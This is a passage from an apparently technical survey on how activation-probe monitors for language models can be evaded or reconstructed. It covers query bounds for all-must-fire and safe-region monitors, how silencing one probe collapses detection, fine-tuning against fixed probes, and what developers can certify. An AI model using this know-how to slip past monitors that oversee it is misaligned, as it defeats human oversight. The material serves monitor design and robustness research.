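Lowd and Meek proved that an evader facing a linear classifier with continuous features can efficiently find a change that evades it and is within any tolerance ε of the smallest possible. If the size of a change is measured by a weighted ℓ1 distance, the smallest one alters only the entry whose classifier weight is largest relative to its weight in the distance. For example, if a probe has weights of 3 and 1 and both entries count equally in the distance, the evader should change only the first entry, because each unit of change there lowers the sum by 3 instead of 1. Their method estimates all the classifier's weights before choosing an entry, so it still reconstructs the classifier.

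With yes/no features, such as whether a word appears in an email, evasion can be easier than reconstruction. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete. Yet if all changes count equally, an evader can efficiently find an unflagged point that requires at most twice the minimum number of changes, without deciding this for every feature.

They tested this on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. A simulated spammer could add or remove any of 23,000 English words. The median attack changed 10 words after about 119,000 queries against the first filter, and 23 words after about 261,000 queries against the second. When the spammer could use only 1,000 randomly chosen words, the medians rose to 12 and 31 words, but the queries fell to about 9,000 and 23,000. No successful attack changed more than 1.5 times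 the minimum number of words. These figures exclude the 28% of runs against the first filter and 16% against the second in which the spammer never found a word that changed the verdict.

### Regions with one convex side

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to any classifier whose flagged or unflagged side is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on that side never leaves it. This includes both kinds of monitor, because an all-must-fire monitor has a convex flagged side and a safe-region monitor has a convex unflagged side.

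An evader can provably find a near-optimal point under an ℓ1 cost without estimating the boundary, which can take exponentially many queries for convex regions in general. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a similar exponential bound for learners that must classify a whole set of points exactly, even when the classes have a margin between them.

For an all-must-fire monitor, the evader needs on the order of

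*L* + √*L* · *n*

queries. Here *L* is the number of halvings that narrow the range of possible costs to the required precision:

*L* = log₂(log₂(*C*⁻/*C*⁺) / log₂(1 + ε)), rounded up

*C*⁻ is the cost of the unflagged point the evader already has, and *C*⁺ is a cost up to which the monitor is known to flag every point. If *C*⁻ is 1,000 times *C*⁺ and the evader will accept a cost 10% above the minimum, *L* is 7. With 4,096 entries and the constants from the proof, the evader needs at most about 57,000 queries. Tightening the tolerance to 1% raises *L* only to 10.

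The bound doesn't depend on the number of probes. It is low because the points within a given ℓ1 cost of the target form a diamond with only 2*n* corners. A convex region that contains all the corners contains the whole diamond, so the evader can rule out every escape within that cost by checking only the corners.

Checking corners isn't enough for a safe-region monitor, because the safe region might touch the diamond in the middle of a face. Nelson and colleagues' method for this case is randomised and takes about *n*⁵ queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is polynomial, but 4,096 entries would require about 10^18 queries, more than any real service would answer.

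### Why an evader needs about *n* queries

Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better against convex flagged regions in general. In the worst case, an evader needs at least as many queries as the larger of *n* and *L*. They prove this by constructing two convex regions that both fit every answer the evader has received so far but share no near-optimal unflagged point.

Suppose the evader has made fewer than *n* queries and knows that the monitor flags everything that costs up to *C*⁺ and passes some point that costs *C*⁻, where *C*⁻ is more than (1 + ε) times *C*⁺. Suppose also that the monitor has flagged every query that cost less than *C*⁻ and passed all the others.

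**The large region.** These answers fit a monitor that flags every point costing less than *C*⁻, so every unflagged point costs at least *C*⁻. The flagged region is convex because the cost function is convex.

The **small region** is the smallest convex region that contains all the flagged queries and the "ball" of points that cost at most *C*⁺. It lies inside the large region, so it contains none of the unflagged queries. A monitor that flags only the small region would therefore have given the same answers.

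**A low-cost exit from the small region.** Any *n* points in *n*-dimensional space lie on a common flat sheet, just as any three points in ordinary space lie on a common plane. There are fewer than *n* flagged queries, so they all lie on one sheet. The ball has thickness in every direction, so part of it sticks out beyond the sheet on at least one side. Let *p* be the point of the ball farthest from the sheet on that side. The small region consists of the ball, points on the sheet and everything between them, so no part of it extends farther out than *p*. The evader can therefore leave the region just beyond *p*, at a cost as close to *C*⁺ as they like.

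If the monitor flags the small region, a near-optimal point has cost at most (1 + ε)*C*⁺, which is less than *C*⁻. If it flags the large region, it flags every point with cost less than *C*⁻. The evader therefore cannot pick a point that is near-optimal for both monitors.

In the plane, the argument also works for two queries. Let the target be (0, 0), let cost be ordinary distance, and let *C*⁺ = 1 and *C*⁻ = 10. The evader queries (6, 0) and (0, 6), and the monitor flags both. The flagged region could be the whole disc of radius 10, or it could be the disc of radius 1 stretched to reach those two points. The evader can escape the stretched disc just past (−0.71, −0.71), at a cost of about 1, but must travel a distance of 10 to escape the large disc.

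The bound of *L* queries uses a different pair of regions. To keep the range of possible costs wide, the defender flags a query if it costs no more than √(*C*⁻ · *C*⁺) and passes it otherwise. Each answer moves one end of the range no further than that middle value, so it reduces the ratio *C*⁻/*C*⁺ to no less than its square root. Starting from 1,000, the ratio is still at least 1.114 after six answers. Two balls then fit all the answers: the smallest that contains every flagged query and the largest that contains no unflagged one. Their lowest escape costs differ by more than 10%, so they have no near-optimal point in common. Bringing the ratio within tolerance therefore takes at least seven answers.

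### Other measures of cost

An ℓ1 cost suits a spammer, who might count altered words. It is less natural for activations, because their individual entries usually have no meaning of their own. The obvious choice for activations is straight-line distance, called ℓ2. Both are ℓ*p* costs, which raise the size of each change to the power *p*, add the results, and take the *p*th root of the total.

The table gives the number of queries for each kind of monitor, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

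| Cost | All-must-fire monitor | Safe-region monitor |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ*p* with *p* below 1 | Same as ℓ1 | No efficient general method known |
| ℓ1 | *L* + √*L* · *n* | *n*⁵ |
| ℓ2 | At least ((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((*n*−2)/2) | *n*⁵ |
| ℓ*p* with other *p* above 1 | Exponential in *n* if ε is small | *n*⁵ |

Under straight-line distance, the all-must-fire monitor becomes the harder one to evade optimally. An evader entering a convex safe region can keep improving on any entry point until they reach the nearest one. An evader leaving a convex flagged region, as the all-must-fire monitor requires, has to find the nearest part of its surface, and finding a nearby exit in one direction may not help them find a nearer one elsewhere.

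The proof of the exponential bound again uses a ball that contains all the flagged queries. Each flagged query rules out a much shorter exit only in directions close to its own, within about 25 degrees for a tolerance of 10%. In three dimensions a few dozen queries could cover all directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the required number is astronomical, unless the evader accepts a much higher cost:

| Accepted cost as a multiple of the minimum | Queries needed, at least |
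|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 10^1,557 |
| 2 | about 10^256 |
| 10 | about 860 million |
| 64 | 2 |

The corner-checking method for ℓ1 costs also works for straight-line distance if the evader accepts a change just over 64 (the square root of 4,096) times the minimum length. Suppose a probe gives all 4,096 entries a weight of 1/64. An evader can lower the sum by 1 by changing one entry by 64 or every entry by 1/64. Both changes have an ℓ1 cost of 64, but their straight-line lengths are 64 and 1. An evader who checks only the corners finds the first change and misses the second.

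These bounds don't protect a monitor with few probes. They hold for convex regions in general, and the hard case is a ball. By the same counting argument, a polytope that stays within 10% of a ball's surface has at least 10^1,557 facets. A monitor with three probes has three facets. An evader who can query any activation could locate each one with about 82,000 queries, then leave the region through the nearest. This does reconstruct the rule, but with relatively few queries. An evader who missed a facet might take a longer way out than necessary but would still get out.

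No cost function in this theory measures whether the behaviour survives, which is what matters to an evader of a probe monitor. A short move in activation space could destroy behaviour that a longer one would leave intact. Some directions may not affect the behaviour at all, so a cost function that measured survival would assign zero cost to moves along them. Nelson and colleagues point out that their guarantee fails when some changes have zero cost, because a zero-cost escape could lie arbitrarily far away in any of those directions. An evader might still find one by chance, but the theory no longer bounds how long that takes.

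### The reply from discrete features

Stevens and Lowd (2013) showed in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* that, when the features are discrete, evading an intersection or union of linear classifiers takes exponentially many queries in the worst case.

A classifier from Lowd and Meek's earlier paper, which passes only two points, helps explain why. It can be built from two linear probes. Suppose there are 100 on/off switches, and the evader wants all of them off. Probe A fires unless exactly the switches in a secret set of 25 are on. Probe B fires unless all 100 are on. Both probes are linear because each counts the switches that differ from a fixed pattern, which is a weighted sum, and fires when that sum is at least 1.

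The monitor flags a setting when both probes fire, so it passes only the secret set and the setting with everything on. The evader knows that the setting with everything on passes, but reaching it takes 100 changes. Reaching the secret set would take only 25, but each wrong guess eliminates just one of about 2.4 × 10^23 candidates. When every change counts equally, an evader facing one linear classifier can always efficiently find a setting that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes, but an evader facing two may have no better option than guessing.

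The difficulty disappears if the switches are replaced with dials that can take any value. The evader can then turn up one dial at a time, leaving the rest at zero. Probe A stops firing once a dial from the secret set passes 24. Testing each of the 100 dials takes a few queries, and the evader never has to learn which other dials are in the set.

Stevens and Lowd also found an exception. When the classifiers use disjoint features, the evader does not need exponentially many queries. Suppose probe A uses only the first 50 switches and probe B only the other 50. As long as the evader leaves B's switches as they were in the flagged target, B keeps firing and the verdict depends on A alone, so there is no credit assignment problem. Probes trained on activations don't normally fit this exception, because logistic regression tends to give some weight to nearly every entry.

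GAVEL's rules combine named elements that are each present or absent. Lowd and Meek showed that an evader who starts from a flagged example can identify any AND of such features with one query per feature, by flipping each in turn and checking whether the flag disappears. That would take 23 queries for GAVEL's 23 elements. GAVEL's phishing rule fires when any one of three pairs of elements is present, and only 253 pairs exist, so an evader could test them all. But the evader would have to switch each element on or off without changing the others, and someone running a tax scam, for example, can't easily remove taxation from the conversation.

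### Text is discrete and activations are continuous

A user of a chat service chooses discrete text, but the monitor reads continuous activations, so neither the easy result nor the hard one applies directly.

Nelson and colleagues assume that the evader can query any point in the space, but a user who sends text cannot. They acknowledge this limit for spam, where an attacker has to turn a list of feature values back into an email. This limit is more severe for a language model, because a word usually corresponds to one known feature of a spam filter but affects thousands of entries in an activation.

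The hardness result of Stevens and Lowd doesn't carry over to text either, because it concerns classifiers that are linear in the discrete features, whereas a probe is linear in the activation, which is not linear in the words. One of the probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained averages the activations of all the tokens in a conversation. If each token's activation depended on that token alone, this probe would be a linear classifier of word counts, much like the spam filters that Lowd and Meek evaded. In a real language model, each activation also depends on the tokens before it, so the effect of adding a word changes with its context. That might make evasion harder, because an evader can't add up the effects of separate changes. It might also make evasion easier, because the same request can be phrased in many ways, each of which moves the activation differently.

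The continuous theory fits better when training changes the model itself, as in the fine-tuning runs against fixed probes, because the activations can then shift by small amounts in many directions. But those runs used the probes' weights and needed no queries.

### Limited, delayed and randomised verdicts

The theory counts queries but attaches no penalty to being caught. In the simplest version of the corner-checking method, each of the seven rounds ends at the first unflagged answer, so at most seven of the roughly 57,000 queries come back unflagged and the rest set off the alarm. A service that suspended an account after 20 alarms would make this attacker use nearly 3,000 accounts. Nelson and colleagues say explicitly that their search does not aim to stay covert, although many real attackers would need to.

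Limits on queries help less against an evader who will accept any version of a request that gets through. The monitor with three independent probes, each catching 90% of misuse, flags 72.9% of attempts. If its errors on different attempts were also independent, someone who tried ten versions of the same request would have a 96% chance of getting at least one through, but would set off about seven alarms. An evader who can't query at all might still find examples of missed misuse in a leaked log.

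The type of classifier also affects how much an evader learns from a few queries. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* derives lower bounds on the number of queries an attack needs from the entropy of the decision boundary, roughly how unpredictable the boundary is to someone who knows the training method but not the data. For one simple two-dimensional problem, attacking a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training example, takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the training set. The paper suggests that linear classifiers may be far less secure against attackers with few queries. That would be a disadvantage for monitors built from linear probes, although the bounds don't cover conjunctions of probes.

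Delaying the verdicts slows an attack but doesn't increase the number of queries it needs. An evader can submit all 8,192 corners of a diamond at once, so the search takes seven rounds, or a week if verdicts arrive a day late. The delay could still defeat the attack if the developer retrained the monitor in the meantime. Lowd and Meek left open whether an evader can succeed against a classifier that keeps changing, as did Nelson and colleagues.

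They also left open the case of noisy verdicts. If the errors are random and independent, an evader can use the standard remedy of repeating each query and taking the majority answer. For a monitor that gave the wrong verdict 10% of the time, sending each query 31 times would make all 57,000 majority answers correct with a probability above 99%, and would raise the total to about 1.8 million queries. Repetition doesn't help if the monitor always makes the same error on the same input.

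Deliberate randomisation gives the defender a little more protection. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, first proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a fixed classifier from data, an attacker can efficiently reconstruct it from its verdicts. Their proof has the attacker apply the defender's learning algorithm to those verdicts, so it does not settle whether an attacker can efficiently reconstruct an all-must-fire monitor. The developer of such a monitor can learn it from separate labels for each concept, which the attacker doesn't have.

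Vorobeychik and Li then considered a defender who picks one of two classifiers at random for each input. An attacker who fits the best single rule to the verdicts has an error of Δ · min(*p*, 1 − *p*), where Δ is the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree and *p* is the probability of using the first. If two monitors disagree on 4% of inputs and the defender uses each half the time, the attacker's rule is wrong 2% of the time. The error can't be large if both classifiers are accurate, because accurate classifiers seldom disagree. In experiments on spam, the benefit of randomising shrank as the defender trained on more data, which they attribute to the classifiers becoming more alike.

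In their models, the defender generally does best by either choosing between the classifiers at random with equal probability or always using the more accurate one. Random choice works better against targeted attacks, while always using the more accurate classifier usually works better against indiscriminate ones.

If each query goes to one of two monitors at random, an evader can look for a point that both monitors pass. Repeating a query ten times would almost always reveal a point that only one monitor passes, since the chance that all ten go to that monitor is about one in 1,000. For two safe-region monitors, the points that both pass still form a convex region, so the *n*⁵ method still works but needs the extra repeats. For two all-must-fire monitors, the evader has to escape a union of two polytopes, which is usually not convex, so the ℓ1 guarantee no longer holds.

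Sometimes no change within the attacker's limits gets past every classifier. Perdomo and Singer (2019) treat this as a game between an attacker and a defender with several classifiers, and show that the attacker may also need to randomise. They compute randomised attacks on linear and deep neural network image classifiers.

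## How far a flagged activation lies from the boundary

Someone who knows a monitor's weights can calculate, without making any queries, the smallest change that moves a flagged activation across the boundary. The size of that change depends on whether the activation has to leave a polytope, as with an all-must-fire monitor, or enter one, as with a safe-region monitor.

### The two distances

Divide each probe's weights and threshold by the length of its weight vector. This leaves the boundary where it was, and the probe's margin becomes

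*m*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* − *b*ᵢ

which is the straight-line distance from a flagged activation *h* to that probe's boundary.

When an all-must-fire monitor flags an activation, every margin *m*ᵢ is positive, and the distance to the unflagged region is the smallest margin. A move of length *d* changes each weighted sum by at most *d*, so a move shorter than the smallest margin leaves all the probes firing. A slightly longer move, directly against the weights of the probe with the smallest margin, stops that probe from firing.

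For a safe-region monitor, *m*ᵢ is the amount by which the activation exceeds limit *i*. Repairing that violation takes a move of at least *m*ᵢ, so the distance to safety is at least the largest violation. It may be longer, because a single move has to repair every violation without causing new ones. The exact distance comes from choosing *h*′ to

minimise |*h*′ − *h*|² subject to *w*ᵢ · *h*′ ≤ *b*ᵢ for every *i*

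This is a convex program, which standard software solves efficiently. Chen and colleagues' steering method for the Safety Polytope searches for an approximate solution to a similar problem.

Suppose three probes have perpendicular weight vectors and an activation passes their thresholds by 0.4, 1.1 and 2.0. If all three must fire, the evader moves 0.4. If any one may fire, the evader has to undo all three. Perpendicular moves don't interfere with one another, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance:

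√(0.4² + 1.1² + 2.0²) = √5.37 ≈ 2.32

The distance also depends on the angles between the weight vectors. If an activation exceeds two limits by 1 each, and θ is the angle between their weight vectors, the distance is 1/cos(θ/2). It is 1.15 at 60 degrees, 1.41 at 90 degrees and 11.5 at 170 degrees. At 170 degrees the safe region is a narrow wedge, and the evader has to move the activation a long way to reach its tip. An all-must-fire monitor with the same two probes has a distance of 1 at every angle.

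Most practical rules mix AND and OR, and the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose each element in GAVEL's phishing rule had its own linear probe, with perpendicular weights. If Create Content had a margin of 1.5 and the three alternatives had margins of 0.4, 1.1 and 2.0, an evader could move the activation 1.5 to turn off Create Content, or 2.32 to turn off all three alternatives. Because the first distance is shorter, increasing the alternatives' margins would not make the rule harder to evade.

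### Silencing one probe

Distances describe one activation. Detection rates describe what happens over many attempts when an evader finds a way to suppress one concept.

If three independent probes each catch 90% of misuse and an evader lowers one probe's catch rate to 10%, a monitor that flags only when all three fire catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%, down from 72.9%. A monitor that flags when any one fires catches 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 99.1%, down from 99.9%. The table adds the rule "at least two fire" and the case where the evader suppresses two probes. The distances in the table are for the activation with margins of 0.4, 1.1 and 2.0.

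| Rule | Distance to the unflagged region | Detection, no probe suppressed | One probe at 10% | Two probes at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fire | 0.40 | 72.9% | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| At least two fire | 1.17 | 97.2% | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| At least one fires | 2.32 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 91.9% |

The rule that resists suppression best also raises the most false alarms, so "at least two fire" is a reasonable compromise here.

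These figures assume that the evader can suppress one probe without affecting the others. If the probes share a direction, one change to the activation may weaken several. This helps an evader facing a monitor that flags when at least one probe fires, but makes little difference against a conjunction, where the evader needs to suppress only one probe.

### A limit on every monitor

A distance of 0.4 is meaningful only relative to how widely activations vary. Suppose ordinary activations are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then limits how far flagged activations can lie from the boundary, whatever the shape of the flagged region.

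Expanding a region by a distance η adds every point within η of it. Among all regions that hold the same share of Gaussian data, a halfspace gains the least from this expansion. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) credits the first proof of this result to Sudakov and Tsirelson in 1974. In the form that *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses, a region that holds a share Φ(*a*) of the data holds at least Φ(*a* + η) after the expansion, where Φ(*a*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *a*.

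Apply this to the unflagged region of a monitor that flags 0.1% of the data:

1. The unflagged region holds 99.9% of the data, and Φ(3.09) = 0.999.
2. After an expansion of 0.5, it holds at least Φ(3.59), or about 99.9835%.
3. At most 0.0165% of the data is therefore both flagged and more than 0.5 from an unflagged point.
4. That is at most 16.5% of the flagged data.

By the same calculation, at least half of the flagged data lies within 0.2 standard deviations of an unflagged point, even if the monitor is a neural network or a polytope with a thousand facets.

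A single probe reaches the limit exactly. The table compares it with two monitors that each combine perpendicular probes, with thresholds set so that each monitor flags 0.1% of the data.

| Monitor | Share of flagged data deeper than 0.5 |
|---|---|
| One probe | 16.5% |
| Safe region with three equal limits | about 14% |
| All-must-fire, each of three probes firing on 10% | about 5% |

The safe-region monitor nearly matches the single probe because very few points break more than one of its limits. The all-must-fire monitor does much worse because its flagged region is a corner, and a point there can leave the region by crossing any one of three nearby boundaries.

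These statements apply to ordinary data, and the 0.1% of it that a monitor flags may be mostly false alarms. Harmful activations could form a separate cluster, well beyond the boundary. If one conversation in 10,000 belonged to a cluster ten standard deviations inside the flagged region, the data as a whole would no longer be Gaussian, and the calculation would not apply to those conversations.

The inequality applies to the harmful cluster itself if that cluster is Gaussian. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a version that bounds the median distance from a Gaussian sample to any region, given the share of samples in that region. If a monitor misses 10% of the harmful cluster, at least half of the cluster lies within 1.28 standard deviations of an unflagged point, or within 3.09 if the monitor misses only 0.1%.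 Both distances are short compared with the distance from a typical member of the cluster to its centre, which is about √4,096 = 64 standard deviations when activations have 4,096 entries.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points out that arguments of this type require concentrated data within each class and a classifier that makes some errors. This argument would therefore not apply to a monitor that flagged every point in the cluster. It also shows only that an unflagged point is nearby, not that the harmful behaviour would continue there.

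### How much data lies near the boundary

The isoperimetric inequality implies that some data must lie near the boundary. A result by Fedor Nazarov limits how much by bounding the region's Gaussian surface area, which is the share of Gaussian data in a very thin layer just outside the region, divided by the layer's thickness. For a single halfspace, this area is at most about 0.4, the peak height of the bell curve.

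With *k* facets, adding up the separate contributions gives at most 0.4*k*. Nazarov's bound grows far more slowly. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2017), in *Detailed proof of Nazarov's inequality*, show that the share of data outside a polytope but within δ of it is at most

δ · (√(2 ln *k*) + 2)

The factor in brackets is 4.8 for 50 facets and 7.3 for a million. For up to ten facets, 0.4*k* is the better bound.

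The proof treats far and near facets separately. A facet more than √(2 ln *k*) from the centre of the data contributes less than 1/*k*, because the bell curve is so low there, and all such facets together contribute less than 1. A nearer facet contributes at most √(2 ln *k*) + 1 times the share of the data that lies outside the polytope and whose closest point on the polytope is on that facet. No data point is counted for two facets, so these shares add up to at most 1. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

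Adding facets can't raise the surface area indefinitely. *Gaussian Approximation of Convex Sets by Intersections of Halfspaces* (2023) cites both Nazarov's bound and an older one by Keith Ball, who showed that any convex region in *n* dimensions has a Gaussian surface area of at most a constant times *n*^(1/4). For an activation with 4,096 entries, *n*^(1/4) is 8.

A small surface area means small accidental changes, such as rounding errors or a slightly different version of the model, will alter few verdicts on ordinary traffic. Adding probes barely increases the number of altered verdicts.

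Rules of the form "at least *k* of *m* probes fire" can have much more boundary than conjunctions. *Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that their Gaussian surface area is at most a constant times *k*√(log(*m*/*k*)) when *k* is at most half of *m*. With the constant set to 1, this gives 8.3 for "at least 10 of 20", while the corresponding formula for "all 20", √(log *m*), gives 1.7. The paper also gives examples whose surface area grows in proportion to *k*, so some rules do come close to the larger figure.

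The proof reduces a vote, which flags an activation when at least *k* probes fire, to an OR, which flags it when any probe fires. An activation is near the vote's boundary if a small shift raises the number of firing probes from below *k* to *k* or more. If each probe is then kept with probability 1/*k*, there is a probability of order 1/*k* that the kept probes include one that the shift switches on and none that was already firing. In that case, the activation is also near the boundary of an OR of the kept probes, and Nazarov's bound limits how much data can lie there. A vote can therefore have at most about *k* times as much data near its boundary as such an OR.

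The algorithm by Patel and Vempala may err on points just outside the flagged polytope, so when the data have no strict margin, it needs a margin small enough that few points fall within it. Nazarov's bound also lets us calculate how small. Gaussian activations with 4,096 entries have a length of about 64, so a margin of 0.01 means 0.64 standard deviations, and much of the data might lie within that distance of the boundary. With three probes, the margin must be about 0.00013 to guarantee that no more than 1% of the data does. For an error of 10% on the remaining data, their formula then gives around e^350 steps, with unknown constants set to 1.

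### Random and chosen disturbances

Only a small part of any random change to an activation points towards the boundary, because the change is spread over thousands of directions. If the activation has 4,096 entries, random noise of length 64 typically moves it by only about 1 along any one probe's weights. An evader who knows the weights can make the whole change in that direction.

Ford and colleagues calculate how far an image lies from the nearest error of an image classifier. If a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. For images with 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. They also tested neural networks on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found errors at roughly the distances the linear formula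 predicts.

The surface area of a rule's boundary limits how often chosen and random disturbances can change its verdict. If at most a share *Kr* of Gaussian data lies within *r* of the boundary, a chosen disturbance of length *r* can change the verdict on at most that share. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, restate a matching result for random noise, which changes the verdict on at most a constant times *K*σ of the data when its standard deviation is σ per entry. When *r* = σ, the two bounds are the same up to a constant, but the random noise can be much longer. With 4,096 entries and *r* = σ = 0.01, the noise has a total length of about 0.64, while the chosen disturbance has a length of 0.01.

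*The Average Sensitivity of an Intersection of Half Spaces* (Kane, 2013) proves the corresponding bound for points whose entries are all +1 or −1. If each entry flips independently with probability ε, a random point moves into or out of an intersection of *k* halfspaces with probability at most of order √(ε log *k*). The same bound holds for unions, and it doesn't depend on the number of entries. With the constant set to 1, flipping 1% of the entries moves at most about 10% of points across the boundary for 3 halfspaces and 20% for 50.

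Kane's proof adds the halfspaces to a union one at a time. Each new halfspace increases the sensitivity by an amount that depends on the share of points it newly covers. Those shares add up to at most 1, so the total grows only with √(log *k*). Kane also uses a random collection of halfspaces, each cutting off about 1/*k* of the points, to show that the related bound on single flips is the best possible up to a constant.

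These averages over ordinary data don't show how a particular flagged activation will respond. When random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per entry is added to the earlier activation with margins of 0.4, 1.1 and 2.0, the all-must-fire monitor stops flagging it about 22% of the time. The safe-region monitor stops flagging it only about once in ten million trials, because the noise has to repair all three violations at once. A chosen move of length 2.32 is enough to evade the safe-region monitor, whereas the random noise has a total length of about 32. A developer who ran only the noise test might wrongly conclude that this monitor was practically impossible to evade.

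### What a developer can certify

A robustness certificate is a proof that the verdict stays the same for every point within some radius. The distances derived above provide one for monitors made of linear probes. For a safe-region monitor, the largest violation certifies a radius (2.0 in the example), and solving the convex program extends it to the full distance (2.32).

More flexible classifiers are harder to certify. Lange and colleagues note that finding the highest and lowest values of a polynomial within a ball is NP-hard in the worst case. A polynomial that classified activations the same way as the monitor would therefore be much harder to certify than the monitor itself.

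The Safety Polytope falls in between because it transforms the activation before applying its limits. If the transformation *g* never stretches a distance by more than a factor of *L*, an activation with a violation of size *m* after the transformation was at least *m*/*L* from the boundary before it. With *L* = 5 and a violation of 2, that distance would be at least 0.4.

Work on images extends certificates of this kind to the input. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a pretrained network to turn each image into a vector and assume that the vectors in each class are roughly Gaussian. They assign a new vector to the class whose Gaussian fits it best, after allowing for the Gaussian's spread and how common the class is. An explicit formula converts the gap between the best and second-best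 scores into a certified radius for the vector. A limit on how much the network can amplify small changes to the image then converts this into a radius for the pixels. The guarantee weakens gradually if the vectors are only approximately Gaussian.

The last step has no ready equivalent for text, because even the smallest change to a message makes the activation jump. A certified ball of radius 0.4 might not contain the activation of any other text. The certificate would then be valid but would not cover a paraphrase, which could change every word of a request and keep its meaning.

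A developer could instead run the model on a fixed list of alternatives. Five options for each of ten words would require checking about 9.8 million texts, and the result would cover only those texts.

The certificate is more useful against direct changes to activations. If a developer can show that compressing the model moves every flagged activation by less than 0.4, an all-must-fire monitor with margins of at least 0.4 will still flag them. The developer has no such assurance if the model is fine-tuned against the probes, because nothing limits how far training can move the activations.

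### Learning a robust rule

Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, show that even when the target is a single halfspace, the learned rule can be accurate without being robust. The fastest methods that tolerate wrong labels output the sign of a polynomial, and the boundary of such a rule can lie close to a large part of the data.

One example is the sign of a product of many entries. With 100 entries, the sign flips whenever any one of them crosses zero. For Gaussian data, about 55% of points have at least one entry within 0.01 of zero, whereas at most 0.8% of points are that close to the boundary of a single linear probe.

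For a single halfspace, Lange and Vasilyan produce a classifier whose boundary is close to only a small share of the data. They penalise sensitivity to random noise during the fit, then smooth the result by checking random points around each input and changing the verdict if most of them disagree with it. The classifier's accuracy matches the best halfspace's to within a chosen error.

Smoothing can fail for intersections, because a monitor that flags only when every probe fires may flag just a thin layer between two parallel boundaries. If the layer is much thinner than the smoothing distance, nearly all the neighbours of a flagged point are unflagged, and smoothing erases the flagged region.

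The 2026 paper by Lange and colleagues avoids the problem with a method that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed. The algorithm fits a polynomial *Q*(*x*, *a*), where the extra input *a* stands for a distance. *Q*(*x*, 0) is the prediction at *x*. *Q*(*x*, *r*) should be at least as high as every prediction within distance *r* of *x*, and *Q*(*x*, −*r*) should be at least as low as all of them.

The training data contain verdicts but no distances, so the algorithm imposes a consistency condition: *Q* must increase with *a* at least as fast as it can change with any movement of *x*. If we start at (*x*, *r*) and move a distance *r* to any nearby point *y* while lowering *a* from *r* to 0, the movement can't raise *Q* by more than the fall in *a* lowers it, so *Q*(*y*, 0) is at most *Q*(*x*, *r*). By the same argument, *Q*(*y*, 0) is at least *Q*(*x*, −*r*). The algorithm keeps the average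 gap between these two limits small, then compares the polynomial with thresholds to produce yes/no verdicts. It can satisfy the condition only approximately, and the proof allows for a small share of points where the limits fail.

For Gaussian data, the fraction within distance *r* of the resulting rule's boundary is at most a constant times *Kr*, where *K* is of order √(log *k*) for an intersection or union of *k* halfspaces. When *Kr* is no larger than about the allowed extra error ε, the running time is roughly *n*^(*K*²/ε²), where *n* is the number of entries in an activation, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For three probes, 4,096 entries and an extra error of 10%, that is about 10^397 steps with the constants set to 1. Tikhonov and Vasilyan's algorithm instead outputs an intersection of halfspaces, which automatically has little Gaussian data near its boundary.

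The number of examples is a smaller obstacle than the computation. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) considers a learner who knows which changes an attacker can make to each input. The learned rule must classify every changed version correctly. The paper proves that, for any set of allowed changes, this takes at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary PAC learning. For three halfspaces, activations with 4,096 entries and an error of 10%, about 135,000 examples are enough if the constant is 1.

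Their learner draws many random subsets of the data, keeping each example with probability one half. It finds the rule with the fewest robust errors on each subset, then takes a majority vote of these rules. The vote needn't be an intersection of halfspaces. Some classes of rules can't be learned robustly without this freedom. In 2019 Omar Montasser, Hanneke and Nathan Srebro described a very simple class that no proper learner, meaning one that must output a rule from the class, can learn robustly. The theorem bounds only the number of examples, so finding the best rule on each subset may take a very long time.

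For a probe monitor, the ideal set of changes would contain every activation at which the harmful behaviour continues. The theorem allows such a set, but the learner must be given it in advance, and developers have no description of it. A ball around each activation is easy to describe but may approximate this set poorly.

The number of examples needed to learn a rule also depends on how robustness is defined. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, requires the learned rule to agree with the true rule at every point the attacker can reach by changing an example, even where the change alters the correct verdict. Under this definition, the number of uniformly random examples needed to learn a plain AND of yes/no features grows exponentially with the number of features the attacker can change. The growth remains exponential even if the learner can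 ask for the true verdict at points near its examples.

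## Whether real activations and real monitors fit the theorems

The estimates for reconstructing or evading a monitor depend on how many probes it has, how much those probes overlap, how close activations come to its boundary and how the activations are distributed. Researchers can study these properties without an attacker, but few have done so with the theorems in mind, so most of the evidence comes from attempts to build better detectors.

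### How many facets a monitor needs

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* examines how many limits a safe-region monitor needs for each of the 14 kinds of harm in BeaverTails. When training on Qwen2-1.5B started from random directions, the best number ranged from 5 to 25. Many of these limits were near copies of one another. In the violence category, for example, each unsafe example broke more limits as more were added, but accuracy stayed the same.

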